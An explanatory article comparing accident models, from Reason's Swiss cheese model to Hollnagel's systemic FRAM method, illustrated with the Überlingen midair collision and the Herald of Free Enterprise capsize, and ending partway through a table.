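# Sequential and systemic accident models, and the objection that layered defenses are a linear picture

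## Accident models, barriers and the Swiss cheese picture

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators use one to decide which facts to collect, and designers use one to decide which protections to build, though many have never written theirs down. In the oldest models, an accident is a chain of events, each setting off the next. In the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed during the 1990s, a row of imperfect protections replaces the chain, and an accident happens only when weaknesses in all of them line up. It is now one of the best-known pictures in safety work, in hospitals as much as in aviation and nuclear power.

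The Swiss cheese picture also has prominent critics. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on nuclear and aviation safety, sorts accident models by the kind of causation they assume, and holds that accidents can result from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer known for her work on software safety, holds that accidents are failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Both think a row of barriers is a poor model of accidents in complex systems.

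### What hangs on the choice of model

In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) distinguish a model, which is a set of assumptions about accidents, from a method, which is the step-by-step procedure for applying them. An investigator who does a root cause analysis (a search for the underlying deficiency whose repair would prevent a repeat) will tend to find a definite cause, while one who works from the Swiss cheese model will tend to find weaknesses that managers or designers left long before the accident. Hollnagel and Speziali doubt that keeping an open mind prevents this. They also do not recommend one method for everything, since an account that explains a worker's injury on an assembly line is unlikely to be enough for an event at a nuclear power plant.

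In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the assumptions built into eight investigation manuals. All eight used what Hollnagel calls complex linear models, a class in which he includes the Swiss cheese model. They conclude that the causes investigators find reflect the model they use, and that each cause then tends to become a specific problem for somebody to fix. Because they studied manuals, their findings are good evidence of what organisations tell investigators to look for, but weaker evidence of what those investigators would have found with a different manual.

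The remedies can differ a good deal. Suppose a hospital physicist checks a radiotherapy plan and misses a dangerous item. Someone who blames accidents on individuals will retrain or discipline the physicist, while someone who thinks in barriers may add a check by a second physicist. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, point out that in an overloaded clinic the same time pressure can lead both physicists to miss the same item, which suggests starting with the workload. Reason would have asked about the workload too, since time pressure and understaffing are among his own examples of what bad decisions higher up do to a workplace.

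### Barriers and an alarm clock

A small example makes the terms easier to learn. Lochbaum (2016), in *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, asks readers to imagine an extremely important appointment early the next morning. A loss is an outcome that everyone wants to avoid, here a missed appointment. A hazard is a source or state of a system that can lead to a loss, here a tired person fast asleep. A barrier is any means of keeping a hazard from causing a loss, here an alarm clock. If a cautious sleeper sets three clocks, for 6:00, 6:10 and 6:20, each is a layer, meaning a barrier in a series with others.

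Engineers call this strategy defense in depth. It uses several barriers so that if one fails, the others can still prevent the loss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy who got past the front line. In its *Defense in depth* entry, the NRC calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers" in nuclear plants, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust.

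The word "independent" matters in that definition. If three clock radios run on the same household current, the other two will still wake the sleeper when one is faulty, but none will sound during a power cut. Lochbaum's own recipe, "Diverse Independent Barriers", also includes the word.

Two more terms describe how barriers fail. An active failure is an error or violation by the person at the front line that has an immediate effect, such as the sleeper waking at 6:00 and switching off all three clocks. A latent condition is a weakness that somebody created earlier, through design, management or maintenance, and that may go unnoticed for years. An example would be backup batteries in the radios that all died two years ago, which nobody noticed because the power never failed.

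### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason studied everyday mistakes before he studied accidents. His doctoral thesis was on motion sickness, but in the late 1970s he began asking students to keep diaries of their everyday errors, according to *Professor James T. Reason C.B.E. 1938-2025*, a tribute by his long-time collaborator Wreathall (2025). He had become interested in these errors after he spooned cat food into the teapot while the kettle was boiling and a noisy cat wanted feeding. The disasters of the 1980s then moved his focus from the psychology of slips towards the organisations in which people make them.

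Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, drew the distinction from inquiries into several of those disasters. One was the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. But the crew was short-handed and overworked, and management was pressing hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. In Reason's view, the people on board had inherited a defective system and created the conditions in which its defects could become apparent.

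Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The institute attributed 52% of the causes to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing. Reason concluded that at least 92% were man-made, but that operators had initiated only about 8%. The 8% appears to cover only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance causes. It leaves out lack of knowledge or training, which made up another 18%. Attributing half of those cases to operators would raise their share to about 13%, which would still leave most of the causes elsewhere.

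Reason argued for attending to latent conditions mainly on practical grounds. Nobody can list in advance everything that tired or hurried people will do, but an inspector can find an unreliable alarm or an unworkable procedure before anyone is hurt. He compared such weaknesses to pathogens that cause no illness until the body comes under some outside stress. The more of them a system carries, the more likely it is that some combination will meet the trigger it needs to cause an accident. He acknowledged that the metaphor was far from a workable theory, and that it would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only after a particular accident. By 1997 he thought the search for remote causes might already have gone too far.

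According to *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model and its critics (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Reason changed his original term, "latent failure", to "latent condition" on the advice of John Wreathall, the nuclear engineer who later wrote the tribute. The new term allows for decisions that create a weakness without being mistakes. For example, a manager who moves money from one maintenance team to another for good reasons still leaves the first team with less.

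### The picture in three versions

Wreathall and Reason first drew the Swiss cheese picture on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987, when Wreathall was staying with Reason. Reason thought that to understand what went wrong, one should first be able to say what ought to go right. Wreathall drew overlapping planes for the parts of a healthy organisation, and Reason added the holes.

Reason's 1990 version has five planes, one behind another. The decision makers, at the back, set goals and allocate money, people and time. Line management is the second plane and carries out their strategy. The third is the preconditions for good work, such as reliable equipment and alert, skilled staff. The fourth is the productive activity itself, and the fifth is the defenses. Each plane can fail in its own way, from a fallible decision at the back to an unsafe act near the front, and an accident requires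 what Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defenses.

Only the last of these five planes is a barrier; the other four represent the organisation's ordinary activities, and problems in one lead to problems in the next. Poor training, for example, can show up as heavy workload or as ignorance of the system, and either can lead to many different unsafe acts. The drawing was meant to lead an investigator back from the person who made the last mistake to the people who had made it likely.

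The drawing, however, showed every bad decision passing through somebody's unsafe act before it reached the defenses. A 1993 variant adds an arrow from managers' decisions directly to the barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze connect the change to Reason's study of accident reports, including those on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which persuaded him that a catastrophe can happen with no active failure. In the alarm clock example, if the power goes off during the night and the backup batteries are dead, the sleeper misses the appointment without having done anything wrong that night.

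The third version appeared in Reason's 1997 book for safety practitioners, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. It has hazards at one end, losses at the other and unlabeled defenses in between. Reason explained that he left out the labels because productive and protective parts are often hard to tell apart. A pilot flies the aircraft and is also one of the main defenses against a crash, so a drawing with separate planes for production and defense would put the pilot on both. Underneath, a triangle holds the workplace and organisational factors that can weaken the defenses, arranged by how far they lie from the event. Without labels, the picture could apply to any industry, but the row of planes no longer showed how a decision in one part of an organisation causes trouble in another.

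Rob Lee, then the head of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the Swiss cheese comparison in the early 1990s. Reason made it famous in an article for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than pilots or nuclear engineers did. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes each defensive layer as a slice with many holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but when holes in many slices briefly line up, the hazard gets through and causes harm.

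*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies the picture to surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site on first meeting the patient, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

People interpret the Swiss cheese drawing differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 study in which Perneger showed it, without text, to health professionals who used the model regularly. Most took a slice for a barrier and a hole for a failure. Only about half read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. That last point is hard to get from the 2000 diagram alone, since only the article around it says which holes are active failures and which are latent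 conditions. So two people who argue about what "the Swiss cheese model" implies may have different drawings in mind, or may interpret the same drawing differently.

Reason made modest claims for the Swiss cheese model. In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which he wrote with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, he conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the model. He added that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that sort.

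### Safety cases and the two charges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author has to state what could go wrong, what prevents it, and why a sceptical reader should believe the prevention works.

Such arguments often rest on several barriers because few barriers are reliable enough alone. The developer of an AI system may train it to refuse dangerous requests, run a classifier over its outputs and review suspicious accounts, knowing that each safeguard sometimes fails. Combining them is attractive partly because it can make failures much rarer. If each of three safeguards lets through one dangerous request in a hundred, and they fail independently, together they let through one in a million.

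Critics make two objections to layered pictures of this kind. The first is that they are linear, because an arrow that passes through the barriers in order leaves out feedback and interaction. In Wong and Pawlicki's example, a flawed procedure leads staff into unsafe acts, the staff under-report those acts, and so managers never learn that the procedure is flawed. Hollnagel made this objection in 2004, and Leveson has called the Swiss cheese model another version of the row of falling dominoes that the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich proposed around 1930.

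Second, Leveson argues in the same passage that the model assumes the barriers are independent, so that a hole in one slice has no bearing on where the holes are in the next. The AHRQ entry describes how this assumption can fail in surgery, when one emergency opens a hole in every slice. The surgeon meets the patient for the first time in the operating room, a hurried technician mislabels the film, and nobody signs the site because the patient is unconscious.

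## Hollnagel's three kinds of accident model

Hollnagel's objection to linear models is part of a classification he published in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004), a book for safety professionals. He divides accident models into sequential, epidemiological and systemic ones, according to how they connect causes with accidents. Other safety writers took up the scheme. *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's field guide to human error, presents roughly the same three kinds. In *Models of Causation* (2012), Toft, Dell and colleagues teach Australian safety professionals a version whose categories are named simple linear, complex linear and complex non-linear.

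### Dominoes and trees

In a sequential model, events occur in a fixed order and each causes the next. Heinrich's domino model of 1931 is the classic case. Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, lists its five dominoes: the social environment (whatever leads people to take or accept risks), a fault in the person, an unsafe act or condition (such as poor planning or dangerous equipment), the accident, and the injury. If the first domino falls, so do the rest. An investigator therefore works back from the injury to the root cause and tries to remove it.

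Engineers draw more elaborate diagrams of this general kind to estimate risks in advance. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each later step, according to whether a component works or fails. In *Modelling of failures*, a talk on risk assessment, Hollnagel (2007) showed one for a pressure relief valve. Its branches depend on whether the valve opens, whether it closes again, and whether the operators block it off within three minutes or within ten. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. In both, the engineer gives each component its own probability of failure and uses these to calculate the risk.

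Hollnagel's main objection in the talk is to the assumption that everything either works or has failed. This is true of a light bulb, but people, he argues, do a little better or worse from one hour to the next, and mostly well enough, which a diagram with two states can't show. He also distrusts how orderly chains of events look. An accident seems orderly afterward because only one course of events took place, but beforehand almost anything could have happened. An event tree shows some of the alternatives, but only those its author thought of.

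Others have found it just as hard to say where the chain starts. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. An investigator could stop at the pilots, since firing the missiles was the last step, but Qureshi points out that there is always an earlier event one could add, and no objective rule for choosing among them. Hollnagel and Speziali object to root cause analysis on logical grounds, because even if an investigator finds the cause and removes it, the same accident may still happen in some other way.

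### Weakened barriers

Epidemiological models appeared when investigators could no longer explain the large accidents of the 1980s as a single chain of events. The name comes from an analogy with disease, in which several factors, some visible and some hidden, happen to combine at one time and place. The Swiss cheese model is the standard example, and the remedy, as Reason urged, is to correct latent conditions before anyone is hurt.

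Hollnagel calls this a "complex linear" model and the domino model "simple linear". In the complex version several lines of causes meet, but he thinks the analyst still breaks the system into elements and explains the accident by faults in some of them.

### Accidents without a failure

Systemic models allow for accidents in which no part has failed. Hollnagel observes that nobody can specify a job in every detail, so people constantly adjust what they do to the time and resources they have. These adjustments are usually useful and often keep the work moving. Now and then, several combine in a way nobody expected, which can lead to an accident.

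His example is road traffic, from work by the psychologist Heikki Summala. Millions of drivers habitually leave too small a margin and make too little allowance for other drivers doing something unexpected. They nearly always avoid a crash, but sometimes several drivers' small margins coincide and they crash. An investigator could call one driver's short gap an error, but most drivers leave gaps like that on most days.

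Routledge, the book's publisher, describes Hollnagel's remedy as combining performance monitoring with barrier functions, instead of eliminating or containing causes. So he kept barriers but objected to explaining accidents only by the holes in them. His method, FRAM, traces how normal variations combine. Leveson's STAMP is also a systemic model, but it attributes accidents to inadequate control.

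| Kind of model | How accidents happen | What the analyst looks for | Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential ("simple linear") | Each event causes the next, in a fixed order | The root cause, or the component most likely to fail | Remove the cause or contain it | Dominoes, event trees, fault trees |
| Epidemiological ("complex linear") | Active failures combine with latent conditions and weakened barriers | Holes in barriers, and the decisions behind them | Strengthen barriers and correct latent conditions early | Swiss cheese model |
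| Systemic ("non-linear") | Interactions within the whole system, including unexpected combinations of normal actions | How ordinary work varies, and which activities depend on each other | Monitor performance and damp the variation, with barriers as well | FRAM |

### One collision, three explanations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided in midair with a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both crashed near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and all 71 people aboard died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's aircraft accident bureau, the BFU, covers the last minutes almost second by second.

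Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and the Zurich air traffic control centre was responsible for both. A single controller was working there, moving between two workstations because a delayed Airbus was approaching a small airport nearby. Both aircraft carried TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which detects other aircraft by their radio transponders and gives pilots spoken instructions. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

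Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic nearby. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. They had begun descending when TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev that night pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. They reported this by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not hear them.

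#### As a chain of events

An investigator using a sequential model can explain this accident as a short chain of events. The controller noticed the conflict too late, the Tupolev crew followed his instruction instead of the one from TCAS, and both aircraft descended and collided. The first two events are the immediate causes given in the BFU report. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* similarly reported that investigators had found mainly human error, although it also mentioned the Swiss air traffic control company's share of the blame. The obvious remedies are to train controllers to spot conflicts sooner and pilots to obey TCAS.

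This story is true, but it leaves out why competent people acted as they did. The BFU saw no reason to doubt the controller's general ability. It also noted that controllers' instructions are in principle binding on crews, so the Tupolev's captain was following the controller as pilots do on every flight.

#### As holes in barriers

An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would soon turn to the control centre. The second controller had gone to rest about twenty minutes earlier, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the radar system had removed a visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning on their own screens and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but could not get through. An audible alarm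 sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it.

The Tupolev's side had latent conditions too. Its pilots had taken a TCAS course but never practised in a simulator. One passage in their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU listed staffing and contradictory rules among its "systemic causes", by which it meant deficiencies in organisations and regulations. In Hollnagel's terms, most of these are latent conditions, and investigators can find them without a systemic model.

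This explains the accident much better than the chain does, and it led to useful recommendations, such as having at least two controllers on active duty at all times. It explains the final forty seconds less well. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the two aircraft the required seven nautical miles apart, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The investigators also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, and they found no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned. Either protection would probably have been enough alone, but the two together led both aircraft to descend.

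Someone who inspected those two slices separately for holes might have passed both. The contradictory manuals were a latent condition, as a defender of the Swiss cheese model can reply. But the weakness lay in how the two protections fitted together, and a drawing of separate slices gives an investigator little reason to look there.

#### As a combination of normal actions

A systemic analysis would begin with what people ordinarily did. One controller often handled the night traffic alone, and the BFU thought one person could generally manage three aircraft. The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory shortly before the first alert, so the captain started the descent by himself. He was busy flying, and then the radio frequency was occupied, so 23 seconds passed between the TCAS instruction and the crew's report of it. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought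 the problem was solved, and moved to his other workstation to answer the Airbus.

On this view, it matters a great deal that the controller could not know what TCAS had instructed the pilots to do. The BFU recommended developing equipment that would send TCAS instructions to the ground automatically. Such equipment would have given the controller a chance to notice the contradiction without waiting for a busy pilot to report it.

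It is hard to know where to stop with this kind of explanation. A trip to the lavatory becomes part of the accident, and dozens of other small things might too. An account in which nearly everybody did what they usually did can also make people seem less responsible than they were. Nobody had assessed the risks of leaving one controller in charge at night, and the backup telephone system was broken. An investigator looking for holes in barriers would probably have found those facts sooner.

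The three analyses all support one remedy. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. This rule breaks the chain of events in the sequential model, corrects a latent condition in the epidemiological model, and stops two protections from interfering with each other in the systemic model. The choice of model matters more for the other remedies, such as extra staff or a data link to the ground.

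### Coupling and tractability

The 2008 survey for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate takes up the more practical problem of how to choose a method for a given accident. Hollnagel and Speziali began with *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complicated that accidents are bound to happen. Perrow placed systems on two scales. The first is coupling, or how closely the parts depend on each other. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. The second scale runs from linear interactions, which people expect and can see, to complex ones, which are unplanned and hard to understand while they are happening. Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems were the most dangerous, and his main example was the nuclear power plant.

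Hollnagel and Speziali kept coupling but replaced the second scale, complexity, with tractability, because "complexity" can refer either to a system itself or to how much one needs to say to describe it. Tractability refers only to description. A system is tractable if people know how it works, can describe it simply, and can finish the description before the system changes. Their examples are a post office and a home furnace. A hospital emergency department is intractable because the work there changes faster than anyone could write it down.

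Crossing the two scales gives four groups, and the survey assigns methods to them as follows.

| | Tractable systems | Intractable systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Swiss cheese, MTO, CREAM | STAMP, FRAM |
| **Loosely coupled** | AEB, HERA, root cause analysis, HINT | None |

MTO, which the Swedish nuclear industry had used since the 1990s, gives equal attention to people, technology and organisation. CREAM is an earlier method of Hollnagel's for studying the conditions in which people lose control of their work. Analysts use AEB to find failed barriers, HERA to classify human errors in air traffic control, and HINT, a Japanese method, to find trends in small errors. The empty group would cover places such as universities, where Hollnagel and Speziali say few notable accidents happen and nobody has needed a method.

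The survey's summary gives the number of methods kept from an initial list of 21 as seven, but the group sizes it lists (four, three, zero and two) add up to nine. Nine is correct. The survey excluded eleven methods, which left ten, and treated one of those, Barrier Analysis, as a relative of AEB. Its closing discussion also refers to nine.

An investigator places an accident by answering six questions. Three are about tractability: whether something similar had happened before, whether the organisation had procedures ready, and whether people quickly got the situation under control. The other three are about coupling: whether the accident stayed within one subsystem, whether its consequences were familiar, and whether they were in proportion to the event that started it.

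Überlingen shows that the answers are not always clear. The collision involved two aircraft and a control centre, and its consequences were far out of proportion to one late instruction, so the system seems tightly coupled. Tractability is harder to judge. The same controller had been involved in a less serious loss of separation in 2001, also while working alone, so the event was not wholly new. Procedures existed but contradicted each other. The question about control does not really fit an emergency that lasted fifty seconds and that nobody controlled. The case probably belongs with FRAM and STAMP, and certainly not with HERA, although European air traffic organisations were using HERA extensively by 2008.

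The procedure is also somewhat circular, because an investigator has to understand the accident a little before choosing a method to explain it. Hollnagel and Speziali recognise this, and reply that an experienced investigator can answer the questions without premature assumptions about the cause. That is hard to reconcile with their own view that nobody begins an investigation with a completely open mind.

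### Kinds of accident, model or method

Writers on the subject easily shift between classifying accident models, accidents and methods. Routledge's description of the 2004 book first lists three types of accident model and then refers to "systemic accidents", as if the accidents themselves came in types. The survey classifies methods by the systems they suit.

The classification works best when applied to models rather than accidents. Investigators can explain the Überlingen accident in all three ways, so it can hardly be sequential or systemic in itself, although one kind of model may explain it better than another. The type of plant also does not settle which kind of model to use. Hollnagel and Speziali regard a nuclear power plant as tightly coupled and more or less intractable, but they would accept a simpler method when only one component or subsystem is involved. The inspectorate adds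 in its foreword that most incidents in the industry are of this simpler sort.

Methods do not always come from a model. The survey cites a 1985 study in which Ludwig Benner compared the models and methods that American government agencies were using. In some cases an agency's model determined its method, as Benner had expected. In others the method came first and shaped the model, and sometimes an agency had kept a traditional form of analysis that determined both.

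### A ladder or a toolbox

Hollnagel and Speziali explicitly reject the view that the three kinds of model represent progress from dominoes to systemic models. They write that FRAM is not a better method than root cause analysis, only suited to different problems. Qureshi comes close to the view they reject when he calls sequential and epidemiological models inadequate for complex systems that combine people and technology.

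Their history of the field does have a direction, though. Industrial systems in the 1930s were mostly loosely coupled and tractable, so simple models were good enough. Systems then became more tightly coupled and harder to describe, and new methods followed, typically 20 years or more later. They even expected the newest methods to start falling short within five or ten years. They also think that a powerful method may work for a simple accident, though inefficiently, while a simple method is unlikely to work for a complex one. The methods can therefore be ranked by power. The more powerful ones cover more cases but take more effort, and since most accidents are fairly simple, it would be foolish to use the most powerful one every time.

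The matching rests on argument. Nobody tried the nine methods on the same accidents to see which gave better explanations, and the authors concede that investigators rarely study one accident in more than one way. Even when they do, there is no obvious independent standard for judging the results. Other criteria have favored different methods. When Benner rated investigation methods on matters such as whether they produced findings free of blame and helped to test the accuracy of those findings, fault tree analysis came among the top three. Hollnagel also invented two of the nine methods, one of which is in the most demanding group. The matching may still be right, since it is plausible that a method for tracing single causes will do badly where causes interact. But it should carry the weight of a reasoned proposal by people with a stake in the answer.

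### Cases on the border

Several well-known tools fit more than one class, and fault trees are the simplest example. Qureshi counts them as sequential, and Hollnagel lists a fixed order of events among their features. Yet a fault tree shows only which failures would together be enough to produce the outcome and, as Qureshi notes, does not show their order in time. Hollnagel and Speziali describe the Swiss cheese model as quite similar to a fault tree, which puts the fault tree on the boundary between their simple and complex linear models.

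Barrier methods fall on both sides of that boundary. AEB and the Swiss cheese model both explain accidents by failed barriers, but Hollnagel and Speziali place AEB in the simplest group. An AEB chart shows only the errors, usually in the order they happened, and in practice analysts who use it recommend strengthening whichever barriers failed. The Swiss cheese model also directs attention to the decisions that weakened the barriers.

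Classifications of CREAM also differ. Qureshi classes it with FRAM as a systemic model. The survey, which CREAM's inventor co-wrote, puts it next to the Swiss cheese model but notes that analysts could in principle use CREAM for intractable systems too.

The hardest case is AcciMap, a method that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed with Inge Svedung around 2000. The survey does not include it among its 21 methods and mentions it only as distantly related to STAMP. An analyst maps and links the events and decisions behind an accident on six levels, from government policy at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, in *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, trace the method's roots to control theory. In Rasmussen's view, the routine work of many people creates the conditions for an accident over time, and then a normal variation in somebody's behaviour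 triggers it. This idea is plainly systemic, and Qureshi classifies Rasmussen's framework that way.

The finished charts can look rather different. Waterson and colleagues observe that AcciMaps typically focus on failures at the six levels, and a chart of failures leading down from ministry to workplace resembles a detailed set of latent conditions. They reviewed 26 studies that used the method between 2000 and 2015 and found that 15 gave no details of how the chart was built. Because so much is left to the analyst, whether an AcciMap is systemic or epidemiological may depend on who draws it. Waterson and colleagues suggest that hybrid models may be worth developing.

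The classification of even the two most famous models in the scheme is disputed. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model as systemic. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) groups FRAM with the domino and Swiss cheese models as linear chains of failure events. Hollnagel's critics and rivals thus accept that the difference between linear and systemic models is important, but disagree about which models are linear.

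## Functional resonance: accidents from normal variation

Hollnagel introduced his own systemic model, the Functional Resonance Accident Model (FRAM), in the 2004 book that set out the three kinds of accident model. Its early users met informally as "the FRAMily". *Framing the FRAM*, a 2020 literature review by Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, including Hollnagel, reports that the users concluded at these meetings that FRAM was a method rather than a model, and that it suited complex work in general as well as accidents. They kept the acronym, which now stands for Functional Resonance Analysis Method.

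Hollnagel (2018), in *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM*, goes further and denies that FRAM contains any model, because the analyst describes the work first and only then finds out how its parts relate. But he bases the method on four principles about how things go right and wrong. Those principles amount to a general account of how accidents happen, so it still seems fair to count FRAM as an accident model.

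### The four principles

Hollnagel's first principle is that success and failure have the same sources. He thinks people produce good and bad outcomes in much the same way, by adjusting to the situation in front of them. Investigators usually assume instead that accidents have special causes, such as a broken part or a mistake, which someone can remove without disturbing the work that goes well.

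He adds that these adjustments, like the margins drivers leave in traffic, are only approximate. Most work succeeds because the adjustments are usually close enough, but occasionally they are not.

Hollnagel's third principle is that outcomes may be emergent. An emergent property of a system arises from how its parts interact and cannot be found by examining any one part. He holds that the variation in one person's or machine's performance is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a failure. Several variations together can still have a disproportionately large effect. He attributes this to his last principle, functional resonance, by which variations can reinforce one another, though they can also cancel out.

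The claim about common sources is the easiest to overstate. Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, describe a mechanic who dropped the bolts while refitting an aircraft's cockpit window and fetched a new set from the workshop. The new bolts were slightly too thin, and the window blew out in flight. Mechanics improvise like this all the time, usually with good results, as Hollnagel would expect. But this improvisation differed from the good ones in the thickness of the bolts, which anyone could have measured before take-off. Even when good and bad outcomes come from the same kind of behaviour, there can be a difference between them worth looking for.

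### How literal the resonance is

In physics, resonance means that a system swings further at some frequencies than at others, so small pushes at the right moments add up, as they do for a child on a swing. Hollnagel's (2008) slides, *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*, use London's Millennium Bridge as an example. The bridge closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed severely as people walked across.

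At work, the bridge corresponds to the performance of one task, and the footsteps to the combined variation of all the tasks around it. Hollnagel distinguishes this from stochastic resonance, in which random noise lifts a weak signal above a detector's threshold. He doesn't regard the variation at work as random, because people behave, and respond to each other, with some regularity. He hopes this regularity will let analysts anticipate trouble.

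The analogy does not go much further. Hollnagel gives no natural frequency for a hospital ward and no equation for how strongly it will respond. He uses the terms frequency and amplitude loosely. In his scheme, people's performance varies quickly and widely, organisations' performance varies slowly but widely, and machines hardly vary unless there is reason to think otherwise. Nothing has to oscillate, and a single unlucky coincidence can count as resonance.

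He also calls the resulting outcomes "non-causal", which is hard to accept because in a FRAM analysis one task affects the next, and that is causation in any ordinary sense. It would be more defensible to say that no single cause is big enough to explain the outcome. Leveson, as already noted, doubts that FRAM escapes linear thinking at all.

### Building a FRAM model

Hollnagel's guide teaches the method using the example of making cup noodles. The analyst first lists the functions, which are the activities needed to reach a goal, and writes each as a verb phrase, such as "to pour boiling water". A person, an organisation or a machine may perform a function. The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects, which FRAM diagrams show as the corners of a hexagon.

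| Aspect | Meaning | In making cup noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | Noodles covered with boiling water, which start the wait |
| Output | The result | Tender noodles |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function begins | A half-open lid, before anyone pours |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A clock to time the wait |
| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The instruction to fill to the line |
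| Time | When, or for how long | Two to three minutes |

Every aspect of a function except its outputs must be the output of another function. The two to three minutes, for instance, are the output of reading the instructions, a function a cook might not have thought to list. Following this rule, the analyst adds missing functions, which could go on forever. To stop, the analyst names some functions as background, treating them as steady for as long as the activity lasts.

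A coupling exists wherever the output of one function is an aspect of another. The full model shows only potential couplings, in no fixed order. To study a particular day, the analyst picks out the couplings that were active then. Hollnagel calls the result an instantiation.

Next the analyst describes how each output varies. The simple version uses two scales, timing and precision. An output may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The next person can use an acceptable output after some adjustment, but has to check or interpret an imprecise one, which takes time away from other work.

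The analyst then traces the variation along the couplings. If the water is not quite boiling, a patient cook waits longer and the noodles turn out fine, but a hurried cook eats them hard. *Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS through exploiting connect community* (2017) locates resonance in the part of the variation that the next function fails to absorb. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor the variation and damp it, or to encourage it where it is useful.

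Hollnagel wants accident analysts to model how the work is done when it goes well before asking what was different when the accident happened.

### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

In 2011, Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft's *Learning From The Past For Pro-activity* applied FRAM to the capsize of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry disaster that Reason had used to illustrate latent failures. According to the British government's page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 193 people died, of whom the 1987 investigation had confirmed 188. Hansard (1987), the parliamentary record, reports that the court blamed the master, the chief officer, the assistant bosun (a senior deckhand) and the company "at all levels of management".

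With help from former Swedish merchant seafarers, Praetorius and her co-authors identified 34 functions in the official report, including sharing cargo duty, trimming the vessel and communicating with the assistant bosun. They rated the conditions for each function, in normal operation and on the night of the accident, using a list of eleven that included available time, training and crew collaboration. Then they connected the functions and looked for places where one function relied on another's variable output.

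A much smaller sketch, based on the official findings and not on their diagram, is enough to show how such couplings work.

| Function | What it relied on | Usual practice | On 6 March 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the crew to their stations | A ship ready to sail (input) | An announcement | The assistant bosun slept through it in his cabin |
| Close the bow doors | The call (input) | The assistant bosun came and closed them | Nobody closed them |
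| Check the doors | A written instruction (control) and a few spare minutes (time) | The loading officer saw that someone was at the controls | The check did not ensure closed doors |
| Take the ship to sea | Closed doors (precondition) | The master sailed unless someone reported a problem | He heard of no problem and sailed |

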